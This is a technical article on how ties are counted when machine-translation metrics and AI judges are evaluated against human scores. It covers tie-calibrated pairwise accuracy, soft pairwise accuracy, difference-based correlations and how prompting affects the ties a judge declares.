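This affected the 2022 results even if nobody exploited it on purpose. MaTESe's average τ_b was 0.281 over 773 texts, while Metric-X's was 0.270 over 1,133. On MaTESe's 773 texts, Metric-X averaged 0.296, so it ranks above MaTESe when both are scored on the same texts.

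Counting an undefined correlation as 0 would penalize a metric for tying translations that the humans also tied. Pearson and Spearman correlations are also undefined when all the scores are equal. acc_eq always has a value, so every text counts for every metric. Anyone who averages correlations over prompts to assess an AI judge should check how many prompts each judge's average includes, particularly if the judge gives whole-number scores out of ten.

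### Precision and recall for ties

A single accuracy figure can hide a metric that is good at spotting ties and poor at picking winners, or the reverse. Deutsch and colleagues therefore also use four more specific measures:

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tie precision | T_hm / (T_hm + T_m) | When the metric ties two translations, how often did the humans tie them? |
| Tie recall | T_hm / (T_hm + T_h) | Of the pairs that the humans tied, how many did the metric tie? |
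| Ranking precision | C / (C + D + T_h) | When the metric picks a winner, how often did the humans pick the same one? |
| Ranking recall | C / (C + D + T_m) | Of the pairs with a human winner, how many did the metric get right? |

In the six-translation example, m1 has a tie precision and tie recall of 1, and a ranking precision and recall of 8/9. The second metric, m2, never predicts a tie, so its tie recall is 0 and its tie precision is undefined. Its ranking recall is 1, but its ranking precision is only 9/15.

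Which of these measures matters most depends on how the evaluator will be used. A developer who uses an AI judge to create preference data should look at ranking precision, because every false winner becomes a false preference in the training set. Ranking recall matters more for choosing the best of several outputs, since a false winner between equal outputs is harmless. Binary-choice benchmarks for reward models measure only ranking recall. They contain no pairs that humans labeled as ties, so a reward model that gives equal answers very different scores can still get a perfect score.

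For COMET-22 on the English–German data, Deutsch and colleagues combined precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. F1 was much higher for ties than for ranking at almost every threshold. Ties are easy to find in this data because they make up more than half of it, so the high F1 is weak evidence that COMET-22 detects ties well. The dummy metric has a tie recall of 1 and a tie precision of about 0.53, so its tie F1 is about 0.7.

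### What WMT has used since 2010

WMT has changed its official statistic for individual translations several times:

| Years | Statistic |
|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | τ_10 |
| 2013 | τ_13 |
| 2014–2016 | τ_14 |
| 2017–2020 | τ_10 |
| 2021–2022 | τ_b |
| 2023 | acc_eq with ε, and Pearson correlation |
| 2024–2025 | acc_eq with ε |

The overall ranking combined results from 201 separate tests in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 6 in 2024, according to *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024). The organizers dropped Pearson correlation in 2024 because people use metrics to rank translations much more often than to estimate an exact human score.

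In 2024 WMT also changed how it tests whether a metric can rank whole translation systems. Exact ties between systems are rare, because each system's score is an average over many texts, but near-ties are common. If the human scores barely separate two systems, ordinary accuracy rewards or penalizes a metric almost at random. WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how sure the human scores and the metric's scores are that one system is better. For each pair of systems, the metric earns

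1 − |p_human − p_metric|

where each p comes from a significance test and is near 0 or 1 if one system is clearly ahead and near 0.5 if the two are level. Suppose p_human is 0.50. A metric with a p of 0.45 earns 0.95, while one that is sure of a winner, with a p of 0.01, earns 0.51. The softer measure also seems to be better at telling evaluators apart. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, sorted evaluators into 20 statistically distinct groups with it and only 10 with ordinary accuracy.

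For individual translations, a high rate of human ties can leave acc_eq with little room to distinguish metrics. In the 2024 English–Spanish test, all 26 metrics scored between 0.680 and 0.689. One of them was a "sentinel" that researchers submitted to test the contest's scoring. It uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. It got 0.680, which means that about 68% of the human comparisons were ties. BLEU and chrF, two long-established metrics that count matching words or characters, did no better than the sentinel. The same 26 metrics ranged from 0.359 to 0.838 when ranking whole systems. Freitag and colleagues gave all six tests equal weight in the final average, so the English–Spanish test of individual translations, with its narrow range of scores, had almost no influence on it. They acknowledge that tests with a wider range of scores may influence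 the average more.

A small gain in accuracy on such a test can be a large gain relative to the always-tie score. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new version of Google's metric raised accuracy on this English–Spanish data from 68.5% to 69.1%, which more than doubled the lead over the always-tie score of 68.0%. Juraska and colleagues also used acc_eq with ε, along with soft pairwise accuracy, to decide which version of the model to keep from each training run, so the way WMT counts ties affects which metrics developers build as well as how those metrics rank.

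### Fewer human ties in 2025

In 2025 WMT kept both statistics but changed how it collected most of the human scores. For 14 of 16 language pairs, raters marked errors and then rated each translation on a slider from 0 to 100, a method called ESA (Error Span Annotation). Two scores on such a slider will seldom be exactly equal, even when the same rater scores two similar translations. The source-only sentinel averaged 0.193 on the language pairs with reference translations, which suggests that only about 19% of the human comparisons were ties.

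General-purpose language models were good at ranking whole systems that year but bad at judging individual translations. GPT-4.1 was in the top group for ranking systems, with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.849, but scored 0.489 on individual translations, well below chrF at 0.554. Claude 4 scored 0.833 on systems and 0.352 on individual translations. Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the results differed from earlier years, including longer, harder texts and a wider range of languages, and call for more analysis.

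Coarse scores may be another reason. A threshold can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break existing ones, so a judge that uses only a few distinct scores will lose points when human ties are rare. Freitag and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2024 for a GEMBA prompt that ranked much lower against ESA scores than against MQM scores. If that is right, part of the gap between chrF and the language models comes from how finely they score translations. A developer could test this by asking the same models to compare translations directly.

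Another approach uses the size of each difference, so nobody has to decide what counts as a tie. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposes correlating differences in human scores with differences in metric scores, comparing only translations of the same text. If humans rate two translations 90 and 91, a metric that slightly prefers the lower-rated one is penalized very little, while a metric that reverses a 50-point gap is penalized heavily. However, Pearson-style correlations are sensitive to outliers, so a few terrible translations can dominate the result. Metrics are also moving toward predicting the size of differences. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post) trains a metric to predict both which of two translations is better and by how much, and tests it with WMT's 2024 procedure.

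For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) showed raters three translations at once before they scored each from 0 to 100. This could make equal scores more deliberate, since a rater can see which translations are getting the same score. In its instructions, WMT told entrants it would run tests on both individual translations and whole systems, but it did not name the statistics.

In 2026, WMT also added a task without comparisons, in which an evaluator decides whether a single translation is free of errors. Most of the human ties in 2022 were between two error-free translations, so an evaluator that does this well should also recognize most ties of that kind. The organizers score the task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for how common each answer is, so an evaluator that called every translation error-free would get no credit, even if most of them were.

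## Setting the score difference that counts as a tie

Deutsch and colleagues used a procedure called tie calibration to find a tie threshold, ε, for each metric. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, applying these thresholds moved Metric-X, whose ε was 0.04, from 11th place to first. The resulting ranking is fair only if every kind of metric can gain equally from tie calibration.

### How tie calibration works

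Tie calibration needs a set of translations that have both human scores and metric scores. The steps are:

1. Calculate how far apart the metric's scores are for each pair of translations.
2. Take one of those differences as ε, and count every pair whose scores differ by ε or less as tied.
3. Calculate acc_eq, the share of pairs on which the metric and the raters have the same result.
4. Repeat with each of the other differences, and keep the ε with the highest acc_eq.

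There is no need to try values of ε between the observed score differences, because a pair changes from a win to a tie only when ε reaches the difference between its scores.

Suppose raters find no errors in translations A and B and one major error in C, so the human scores are 0, 0 and −5. A metric gives the three translations 0.90, 0.88 and 0.60. The table includes an ε of 0, which adds no ties.

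| Pair | Human result | Metric difference | ε = 0 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.28 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Tie | 0.02 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| B and C | B wins | 0.28 | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A and C | A wins | 0.30 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| acc_eq | | | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

With ε at 0, the metric's only mistake is scoring A slightly higher than B. An ε of 0.02 corrects this by making them a tie, without changing the other pairs, so tie calibration would select 0.02. At 0.28, the metric also counts B and C as tied, even though C has a major error.

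Ties made this way are not transitive. When ε is 0.28, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. These pairwise results don't put all three translations in order, so a full ranking should use the original scores.

Thresholds for different metrics are not comparable, because each metric has its own scale. On the English–German data, the best threshold, ε, was 0.11 for COMET-22 and 4 for GEMBA-GPT-4, whose scores run from 0 to 100. For GEMBA-GPT-3.5 it was 15, so scores of 80 and 95 counted as equal. MaTESe already tied more pairs than the raters did, and its best ε was 0.

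Using a single ε also means treating a gap of a given size the same everywhere on the scale. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change. However, the ties that ε added to Metric-X's scores for Chinese–English fell disproportionately between high-scoring translations. Most of them seemed to be between two error-free translations. Deutsch and colleagues suggest first finding the score above which a translation counts as perfect, then calibrating ε on the remaining pairs. At least the ties between perfect translations would then be transitive.

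### Why the best threshold changes between datasets

Deutsch and colleagues suggest reading ε as the point at which a difference in a metric's scores becomes significant, at least for one dataset. Tie calibration looks for the difference above which the raters are more likely to have agreed with the metric's choice than to have called a tie, and that point depends on how often the raters record ties. This is a looser sense of "significant" than the statistical one, because tie calibration does not test whether a difference could be due to chance.

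Suppose a metric scores the two translations 0.05 apart in each of 100 pairs. Raters called 50 of the pairs ties, preferred the higher-scoring translation in 35 and preferred the other in 15. Calling all 100 pairs ties is right 50 times, and picking the higher-scoring translation is right 35 times, so the tie threshold ε should be at least 0.05. A second dataset is the same except that it has half as many human ties. Calling every pair a tie is now right 25 times, and picking the higher-scoring translation is still right 35 times, so ε should be below 0.05. The best threshold is different even though the metric and the raters' standards are the same.

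Deutsch and colleagues chose ε for the metric BLEURT-20 on WMT's 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, and the reverse. For English–German, the best ε differed by 0.03 between the two years, and using the wrong year's value changed acc_eq by about 2% in relative terms. For Chinese–English, the threshold did not transfer. The best ε for 2021 was close to 0, and Deutsch and colleagues suspect this was because only 23% of the human comparisons that year were ties, compared with just over 40% in 2022. Two years and one metric are limited evidence, though.

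### Do continuous metrics have an unfair advantage?

Deutsch and colleagues chose each metric's ε on the same data they used to rank the metrics. They acknowledge that it would be better if thresholds carried over between datasets, because score differences would then be easier to interpret. But they argue that the comparison is still fair, since every metric gets the best threshold for that data. They also cite a precedent in speech translation, where evaluators have used a sentence splitter tuned to the test set.

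*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti et al., 2024) objects that the search for ε helps some metrics more than others. A continuous metric such as COMET can return any value in a range, so a small change in ε adds or removes only a few ties, and the metric can closely match the human tie rate. A discrete metric has only a few possible scores, so it starts with many ties that no threshold can break, and raising ε adds new ones in large batches.

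Perrella and colleagues tested this with sentinels, like the source-only one in WMT's 2024 contest. A sentinel should do badly, or at least no better than the metric it is based on, so a high rank is a sign that something is wrong with the scoring. For this test, they copied MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, and added random noise to each copy's scores. The noise was too small to reverse the order of any two different scores, so it only put tied translations in a random order. A fair measure would therefore not rank the copies above the originals.

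They then removed tied or untied pairs at random from WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, where 24% of human comparisons were ties, to create versions with different tie rates. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies scored far higher than the originals. With no human ties, the noisy copy of GEMBA-MQM ranked second among the tested metrics, while the original ranked second to last. As human ties became more common, the copies' scores converged with those of the originals.

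Both results follow from how acc_eq is calculated. Consider 100 pairs that GEMBA-MQM ties. If the raters tied 20 of them and picked a winner in the other 80, GEMBA-MQM is right 20 times, while random choices would be right about 40 times. If the raters tied 60, GEMBA-MQM is right 60 times and random choices about 20 times. Random choices do better whenever the raters tied fewer than a third of the pairs. Tie calibration can select the better option for a noisy copy but not for GEMBA-MQM itself, because a tiny ε keeps the copy's random choices and a slightly larger one turns them all back into ties.

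The best thresholds changed as Perrella and colleagues expected. For both discrete metrics, the best ε stayed at 0 until human ties made up 39% of the pairs, and then rose in jumps. MaTESe's best ε was the same at every tie rate from 44% to 56%, while the continuous metrics' thresholds kept changing over that range. WMT test sets have had human tie rates from 15% to 53%, so the problem affects real contests.

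Deutsch and colleagues argued that acc_eq has no systematic bias for or against ties, because breaking ties at random risks losing correct ones. The noise experiment shows that the gain from doing so outweighs this risk when human ties are rare. Any such gain is a fault in the measure, because the noise contains no information about translation quality. The fault is milder than the one they had found in τ_10, under which random tie-breaking could never lower a score.

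Choosing ε on separate data does not solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration, varied the tie rate in that portion and scored the metrics on the other 80%. The ranking changed with the calibration tie rate. Continuous metrics had ε fitted to that rate, which hurt their results when the test data had a very different one. They should keep their advantage when the two rates are similar.

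Perrella and colleagues therefore have no clear recommendation for a fair way to calibrate, but they prefer separate data, because its tie rate will at least not be identical to the test set's. In the longer term, they propose studying what a given difference in a continuous metric's scores means to people, and using the results to set fixed ranges within which scores count as tied. Kocmi and colleagues have studied what such differences mean for whole translation systems. A fixed range would not adapt to each test set's tie rate, and it would make the scores easier to interpret.

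Perrella and colleagues also trained three sentinels on past human scores. One receives only the source text, one only the reference translation, and one only the translation under evaluation. When they compared WMT's 2023 Chinese–English translations across different source texts, the source-only sentinel ranked fourth by Pearson correlation and GEMBA-MQM seventh. When they compared only translations of the same text, the source-only sentinel fell to last place and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first. This is strong evidence for grouping translations by source text, however ties are handled.

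### Comparing systems without a threshold

Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure for whole systems since 2024, needs no ε. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) proposed it to replace pairwise accuracy, which counts how often a metric and the raters favor the same system, no matter how small the difference in scores.

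Its p-values come from a permutation test. A program shuffles the scores 1,000 times. In each shuffle, it randomly swaps the two systems' scores or leaves them alone for each source text, then recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead. If the first system is ahead by 10 points and only 1% of the shuffles give it a lead at least that large, p is 0.01. If it is instead behind by 10 points, p is about 0.99, and if the systems are level, p is about 0.5.

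The program does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's scores, and the metric earns 1 − |p_human − p_metric|. Pairwise accuracy is what remains if one rounds both p-values to 0 or 1 first. These made-up cases show the difference:

| Human p | Metric p | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
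| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the second row, the metric scores the right system higher, but only barely. In the third, the raters and the metric both score the systems as nearly equal, but pairwise accuracy counts the trivial difference as a full error.

Rounding also creates ties between the metrics themselves. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different scores, and five metrics shared one of them. Soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 different scores, and 163 of the 210 pairs of metrics differed significantly, compared with 108 under pairwise accuracy. Its rankings also changed less when Thompson and colleagues removed some of the translation systems. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true ranking of the metrics, and a stable, precise measure could still favor the wrong ones.

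*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calls soft pairwise accuracy a heuristic because a p-value does not measure the size of a difference. With enough texts, even a trivial difference between two systems will have a p-value near 0 or 1. Soft pairwise accuracy then reduces to ordinary pairwise accuracy, so its tolerance for near-ties depends on the size of the test set.

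### Human raters ranked among the metrics

If human judgment is the gold standard, a second team of raters should agree with the first team more closely than any metric does. Proietti and colleagues checked this on seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024 by ranking human raters alongside the metrics. One set of MQM scores served as the reference. No rater could contribute to both the reference and a competing set of scores, because people tend to agree with themselves. This rule, and the requirement that every team had rated the same texts, left only 145 texts in one test set.

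The human raters did much worse under acc_eq with ε than under soft pairwise accuracy. The table shows some of their ranks. Evaluators share a rank if the difference between them is not statistically significant.

| Test set | How the raters scored | Rank by soft pairwise accuracy | Rank by acc_eq with ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | 0 to 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 2020 Chinese–English | 0 to 6 | 1 | 13 |
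| 2022 English–German | MQM, second team | 1 | 6 |
| 2022 English–German | MQM, third team | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 English–Chinese | 0 to 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 2023 English–German | 0 to 100 | 2 | 14 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | 0 to 100 | 4 | 22 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | ESA | 2 | 8 |

Part of the gap arises because the two measures produce different numbers of ranks. In the 2020 English–German test, soft pairwise accuracy sorted the evaluators into 8 ranks and acc_eq sorted them into 18, so the drop from rank 2 to rank 9 is smaller than it seems. But the raters in the table's first row still fell by score alone, from 5th to 14th of 38 evaluators.

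Proietti and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the bias seen in the noise experiment, where acc_eq with ε favored continuous scores. People give discrete ones. This explanation fits the raters who had only seven scores to choose from. It less obviously fits those who used a 0–100 scale, although that scale had seven labeled marks and many raters may have stayed close to them. Raters' random errors are a simpler explanation and probably also contribute. They largely cancel out in soft pairwise accuracy, which uses averages over many translations, but acc_eq counts every error on every pair.

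Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics now judge translations better than people do. Some of the human scores may have been careless, since most of the human raters in the 2023 English–German test shared a rank with the word-matching metric BLEU, even by soft pairwise accuracy. A metric might also beat a second team of raters because it has learned the first team's habits. Many metrics train on MQM scores from earlier years, so they can learn how severely those raters mark errors and how often they give two translations the same score, an advantage that a person using a different scale doesn't have.

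### Correlating the differences

DiIanni and Deutsch call their correlation of score differences Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). For each pair of translations of the same text, let h be the difference between the human scores and m the difference between the metric's scores. Then

PDP = Σ hm / √( Σ h² × Σ m² )

where each sum covers all pairs from all texts. This is an ordinary Pearson correlation, simplified because the calculation includes each difference in both directions, which makes the averages 0.

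For translations A, B and C above, the human differences are 0, 5 and 5, and the metric differences are 0.02, 0.28 and 0.30. The top of the fraction is 2.9 and the bottom is about 2.905, so PDP is 0.998. The metric's slight preference for A over B barely lowers PDP, whereas it lowered acc_eq by a third when there was no threshold.

DiIanni and Deutsch compared the two measures on evaluators whose proper place in a ranking seems clear. A sentinel given only the translation can judge its fluency but not its accuracy, so it should rank low. Raters who score the same translations again should rank high.

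| Evaluator and data | Rank by acc_eq with ε | Rank by PDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency-only sentinel, 2024 English–German | 6 | 16 |
| Fluency-only sentinel, 2024 Japanese–Chinese | 12 | 21 |
| Fluency-only sentinel, 2024 English–Spanish | 10 | 7 |
| Second round of human scores, 2023 English–German | 5 | 1 |
| Third round of human scores, 2023 English–German | 8 | 2 |

PDP ranks these evaluators more sensibly in every case except English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch consider that result less reliable because so many of the Spanish translations had perfect scores. On the 2023 Chinese–English data, PDP also ranked human raters higher than acc_eq did, but it still ranked a metric, XCOMET-Ensemble, first.

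The evidence from the sentinel assumes that the translations in a test don't differ mainly in how well they read, because if they did, a fluency-only metric would rightly rank high. Proietti and colleagues raise that possibility for the 2024 English–Spanish test, where the same sentinel did as well as a team of human raters by soft pairwise accuracy and better by acc_eq.

A further experiment shows more directly what each measure rewards. DiIanni and Deutsch used the raters' own marks from the 2024 English–German data to build imaginary metrics, each of which detects one type of error perfectly and misses everything else. The results for two of them are striking when set beside those for the real metrics:

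| Imaginary metric | Errors it detects | Average penalty | acc_eq with ε | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 1,884 | 0.14 points | 0.526 | 0.038 |
| Output that isn't a translation at all | 39 | 25 points | 0.431 | 0.459 |
| Best real metric | – | – | 0.542 | 0.443 |

A perfect punctuation checker would have scored the same as the fourth-best real metric under acc_eq, because punctuation errors are minor but common, and each one can turn a human tie into a narrow win. PDP is sensitive to outliers because it squares the differences, which gives a few enormous gaps most of the influence. A program that recognizes 39 disastrous outputs and nothing else would have beaten every real metric in the contest under PDP.

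DiIanni and Deutsch found the same weakness when they added artificial errors to the human scores. PDP was more robust than acc_eq when they added a little random noise to every score, but less robust when they changed a single score to an extreme value. They consider this acceptable because noise is always present and people can find outliers by inspecting the data. They suggest limiting extreme scores, which would be sensible for any test with a few catastrophic outputs. PDP also assumes that all raters spread their scores equally widely.

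### Measuring how many human scores a metric saves

Gao and colleagues also work with score differences, but they use a metric to supplement a small number of human scores. Suppose people have scored two systems on 100 texts, and a metric has scored them on 1,000. The method takes the difference between the systems' metric scores on the texts that people haven't scored, then uses the 100 texts with both kinds of score to correct for the metric's errors. This gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in human scores, which is more precise than an estimate from the human scores alone if the metric is any good.

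The gain in precision depends on how well the metric's score differences correlate with the human ones for that pair of systems. The square of the correlation is roughly the share of human scores that the metric saves. A correlation of 0.6 would save about 36%, so 64 human scores would give about the same precision as 100 without the metric. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and call it the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). On the 2022 English–German data, with a larger set of metrics than Thompson and colleagues used, 412 of 465 pairs of metrics differed significantly under PPSR, compared with 306 under soft pairwise accuracy. PPSR's rankings were more similar to those of PDP than to those of the existing measures for whole systems.

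PPSR doesn't measure agreement, because squaring the correlation removes its sign. A metric that consistently scores the worse translation higher can get as high a PPSR as one that consistently does the opposite. This is fine for this method, because the human scores correct the direction, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who uses the metric alone.

The same study shows why a significant difference in a metric's scores is weak evidence about what people would prefer. Gao and colleagues used GEMBA's scores alone to calculate 95% confidence intervals for the difference between systems. The intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference in human scores only about 30% of the time. A large test set makes a metric's average more precise but doesn't reduce the metric's bias. A developer needs at least some human scores to claim that people would find one system better.

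### Which measure to use

| Purpose | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a judge to label individual pairs, ties included | acc_eq with ε | Set ε on separate data with a similar tie rate |
| Create preference data with few false winners | Ranking precision | Report how many pairs are left after raising ε |
| Avoid large mistakes about individual outputs | PDP | Limit extreme scores |
| Choose a metric to rank whole systems | Soft pairwise accuracy | Report the number of texts |
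| Reduce the cost of human evaluation | PPSR | Keep collecting some human scores |

A developer who wants to use an AI judge on new comparisons has to fix ε before seeing any human verdicts. Choosing ε on the test set will overstate how well the judge will do, particularly if ties are more or less common in use than in the test. It is better to label a few hundred typical comparisons, choose ε on those and test it on others. Deutsch and colleagues note that the search for ε can aim for any balance between precision and recall instead of maximizing acc_eq. For example, a developer building a preference dataset might choose the smallest ε at which 90% of the judge's winners are correct.

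For a contest between existing metrics, calibration on the test set is easier to defend, as long as all the metrics give finely graded scores. If some of them use only a few distinct scores, as many AI judges do, the organizers should also evaluate a copy of each with its ties broken at random. If a copy does better than the original, that suggests the measure penalizes coarse scores.

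## Asking an AI judge for a verdict that may be a tie

Many AI judges give coarse scores, which create ties that a tie threshold can't break. A developer can instead ask the judge to compare two answers directly, but then has to choose whether to offer a tie, how strongly to encourage one, and what to record when swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict.

### What ties cost when picking the best answer

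Ties matter most when a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, which is called best-of-n selection. If several answers share the top score, a program has to choose among them at random. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measures the damage with recovery:

recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best answer − quality of random choice)

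Each quality is an average over all prompts. A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that does no better than chance has 0%.

Landesberg's example has four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice has an expected quality of 0.7425, which is 0.1575 below the best answer.

| Top score goes to | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
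| The 0.90 answer | 0.90 | 100% |
| The 0.90 and 0.70 answers | 0.80 | 37% |
| All four answers | 0.7425 | 0% |
| The 0.70 answer | 0.70 | −27% |

A tie at the top can still be useful if it includes the best answer and excludes weaker ones. Picking the wrong winner can be worse than declaring all the answers tied.

Landesberg tested GPT-5, whose coarse scores tied 67% of pairs, on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A smaller test on 500 of the prompts compared five other judges:

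| Judge | Pairs tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Four of these judges had similar tie rates but very different recoveries, so tie rate alone is a poor indicator of how well a judge selects answers.

Averaging several scores for the same answer breaks many ties but improves accuracy only slightly. On 500 prompts, two or more answers shared the top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores per answer cut that to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when they were close gave almost the same accuracy (51.0%) with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

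### When direct comparison helps

On 7,000 matched pairs, comparing the two answers directly instead of scoring them separately removed most of GPT-5's ties and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Among the pairs that had tied under separate scoring, the judge's direct comparison was right 66.3% of the time when the quality gap was small and 94.1% when it was large.

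The advantage disappeared when Landesberg had judges choose among four answers by comparing all six possible pairs:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and recovery from GPT-5's scores was only 21.0% in the main test, so the percentages may not be typical. Another analysis, of 3,741 prompts, favored comparisons by 51.3% to 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The evidence supports direct comparison for choosing between two answers, but for larger sets, a developer should test both methods on the real task.

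### Offering a tie

Landesberg's comparison prompt allowed a tie "only if the responses are truly indistinguishable in quality". That wording probably helps explain why GPT-5 declared a tie on only 3.9% of the matched pairs. In the main test, 16.1% of pairs had equal reference scores, so the judge may have picked winners between some equally good answers.

Other judges call ties too often. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people called 14–18% of argument pairs a tie, depending on the aspect of quality, while one model did so for 63–74%, depending on the prompt. Larger models gave fewer ties. *GenArena* (2026), a study of judges for generated images, found that a judge with a tie option called nearly 40% of pairs neutral when people had seen a clear winner. Its accuracy on pairs where people had picked a winner was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to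 pick one itself.

These figures suggest that the image judge would have been right on roughly 70% of the pairs it called neutral. Like the crowdworkers who judged dots and web pages, it had some information that it didn't use when it could call a tie. But a test in which every pair has a winner will always make the tie option look bad, because no tie can be correct.

### How stricter prompts hide real differences

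Developers sometimes want more ties, because judges can prefer one of two equal answers for its appearance. Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, to measure what it costs to discourage this. Its main pairs compare a plain answer with one that displays citations, source labels or similar signs of evidence:

| Kind of pair | How the answers differ | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | One adds citations to the same content | Tie by design |
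| Borderline | The plain answer is slightly more specific | Both annotators preferred it in 1 of 100 pairs |
| Moderate gap | The answer with citations lacks a step of evidence | Both annotators preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 pairs |

In one moderate-gap pair, both answers say that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The answer with citations leaves out the evidence that connects the Black Seminoles to the community there.

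Zhao and colleagues wrote five prompts, from permissive to strict:

- **Prompt 0:** Choose the better answer, or a tie if they are equally good.
- **Prompt 1:** Do not prefer an answer just because it looks well sourced.
- **Prompt 2:** Ignore citation formatting, length and polish unless they affect correctness or add necessary information.
- **Prompt 3:** Judge correctness first. If both answers are correct, use the completeness of the support or the reasoning to break the tie.
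- **Prompt 4:** Call a tie if both final answers are correct, even if one has better support or reasoning.

With prompt 0, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of comparisons between equal answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Under the strictest instructions, all three tied every one of these comparisons. The moderate-gap pairs show what that cost:

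| Share of moderate-gap comparisons tied | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3% | 17% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 2% | 10% | 8% | 74.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 57% | 48% |

A developer who tested only equal pairs would pick prompt 4, which is the worst prompt for finding real differences. Prompt 4 tells judges to ignore better reasoning, so their ties under it are not really mistakes. Prompt 3, by contrast, tells the judge to use missing support as a tiebreaker, yet Claude still tied 28.5% of comparisons. Those ties were almost no help in finding the pairs that people considered equal, because annotators tied only about 12% of them, compared with 9% of all pairs.

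Ties on the borderline pairs are easier to defend. With prompt 2, the three commercial judges called ties on 93–99.5% of these pairs, and at least one annotator had called a tie on 96% of them. GPT-5.5 also called almost no ties on pairs with moderate gaps, so prompt 2 or 3 would suit it well, but both prompts are riskier for DeepSeek.

The effect also depends on the material. Zhao and colleagues made 50 more pairs from financial questions, in which one answer skipped a step of the calculation. With prompt 3, Claude picked the better answer 94% of the time and DeepSeek 46%. Claude still picked it 91% of the time when the prompt was reworded with the same meaning, but called every pair a tie when told to do so whenever the final answers matched. The most important part of the prompt is therefore whether it lets better reasoning break a tie.

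### A remedy with two calls

Zhao and colleagues also tested a method called TRACE, which removes the citations before the judge compares the answers. In the first call, the judge fills in a form for each answer. The form has fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty, but none for source labels or formatting. In the second call, the judge compares the two forms without seeing the original answers.

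With TRACE, each of the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons with a moderate gap between the answers. TRACE also kept most of the correct ties. When two complete answers differed mainly in their citations, GPT-5.5 called a tie in all 400 comparisons, Claude in 399 and DeepSeek in 372.

TRACE used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19–22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. The judge can also make errors when filling in the forms. In addition, the form includes a question about missing support, which is the defect that Zhao and colleagues put into the moderate-gap pairs. The first call may therefore do most of the judging, and the method may work less well for differences that the form doesn't mention, such as a clearer explanation.

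### When swapping the answers flips the verdict

A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that three judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% of the pairs. A common rule is to run each comparison in both orders, keep the winner if the verdicts agree, and record a tie if they don't.

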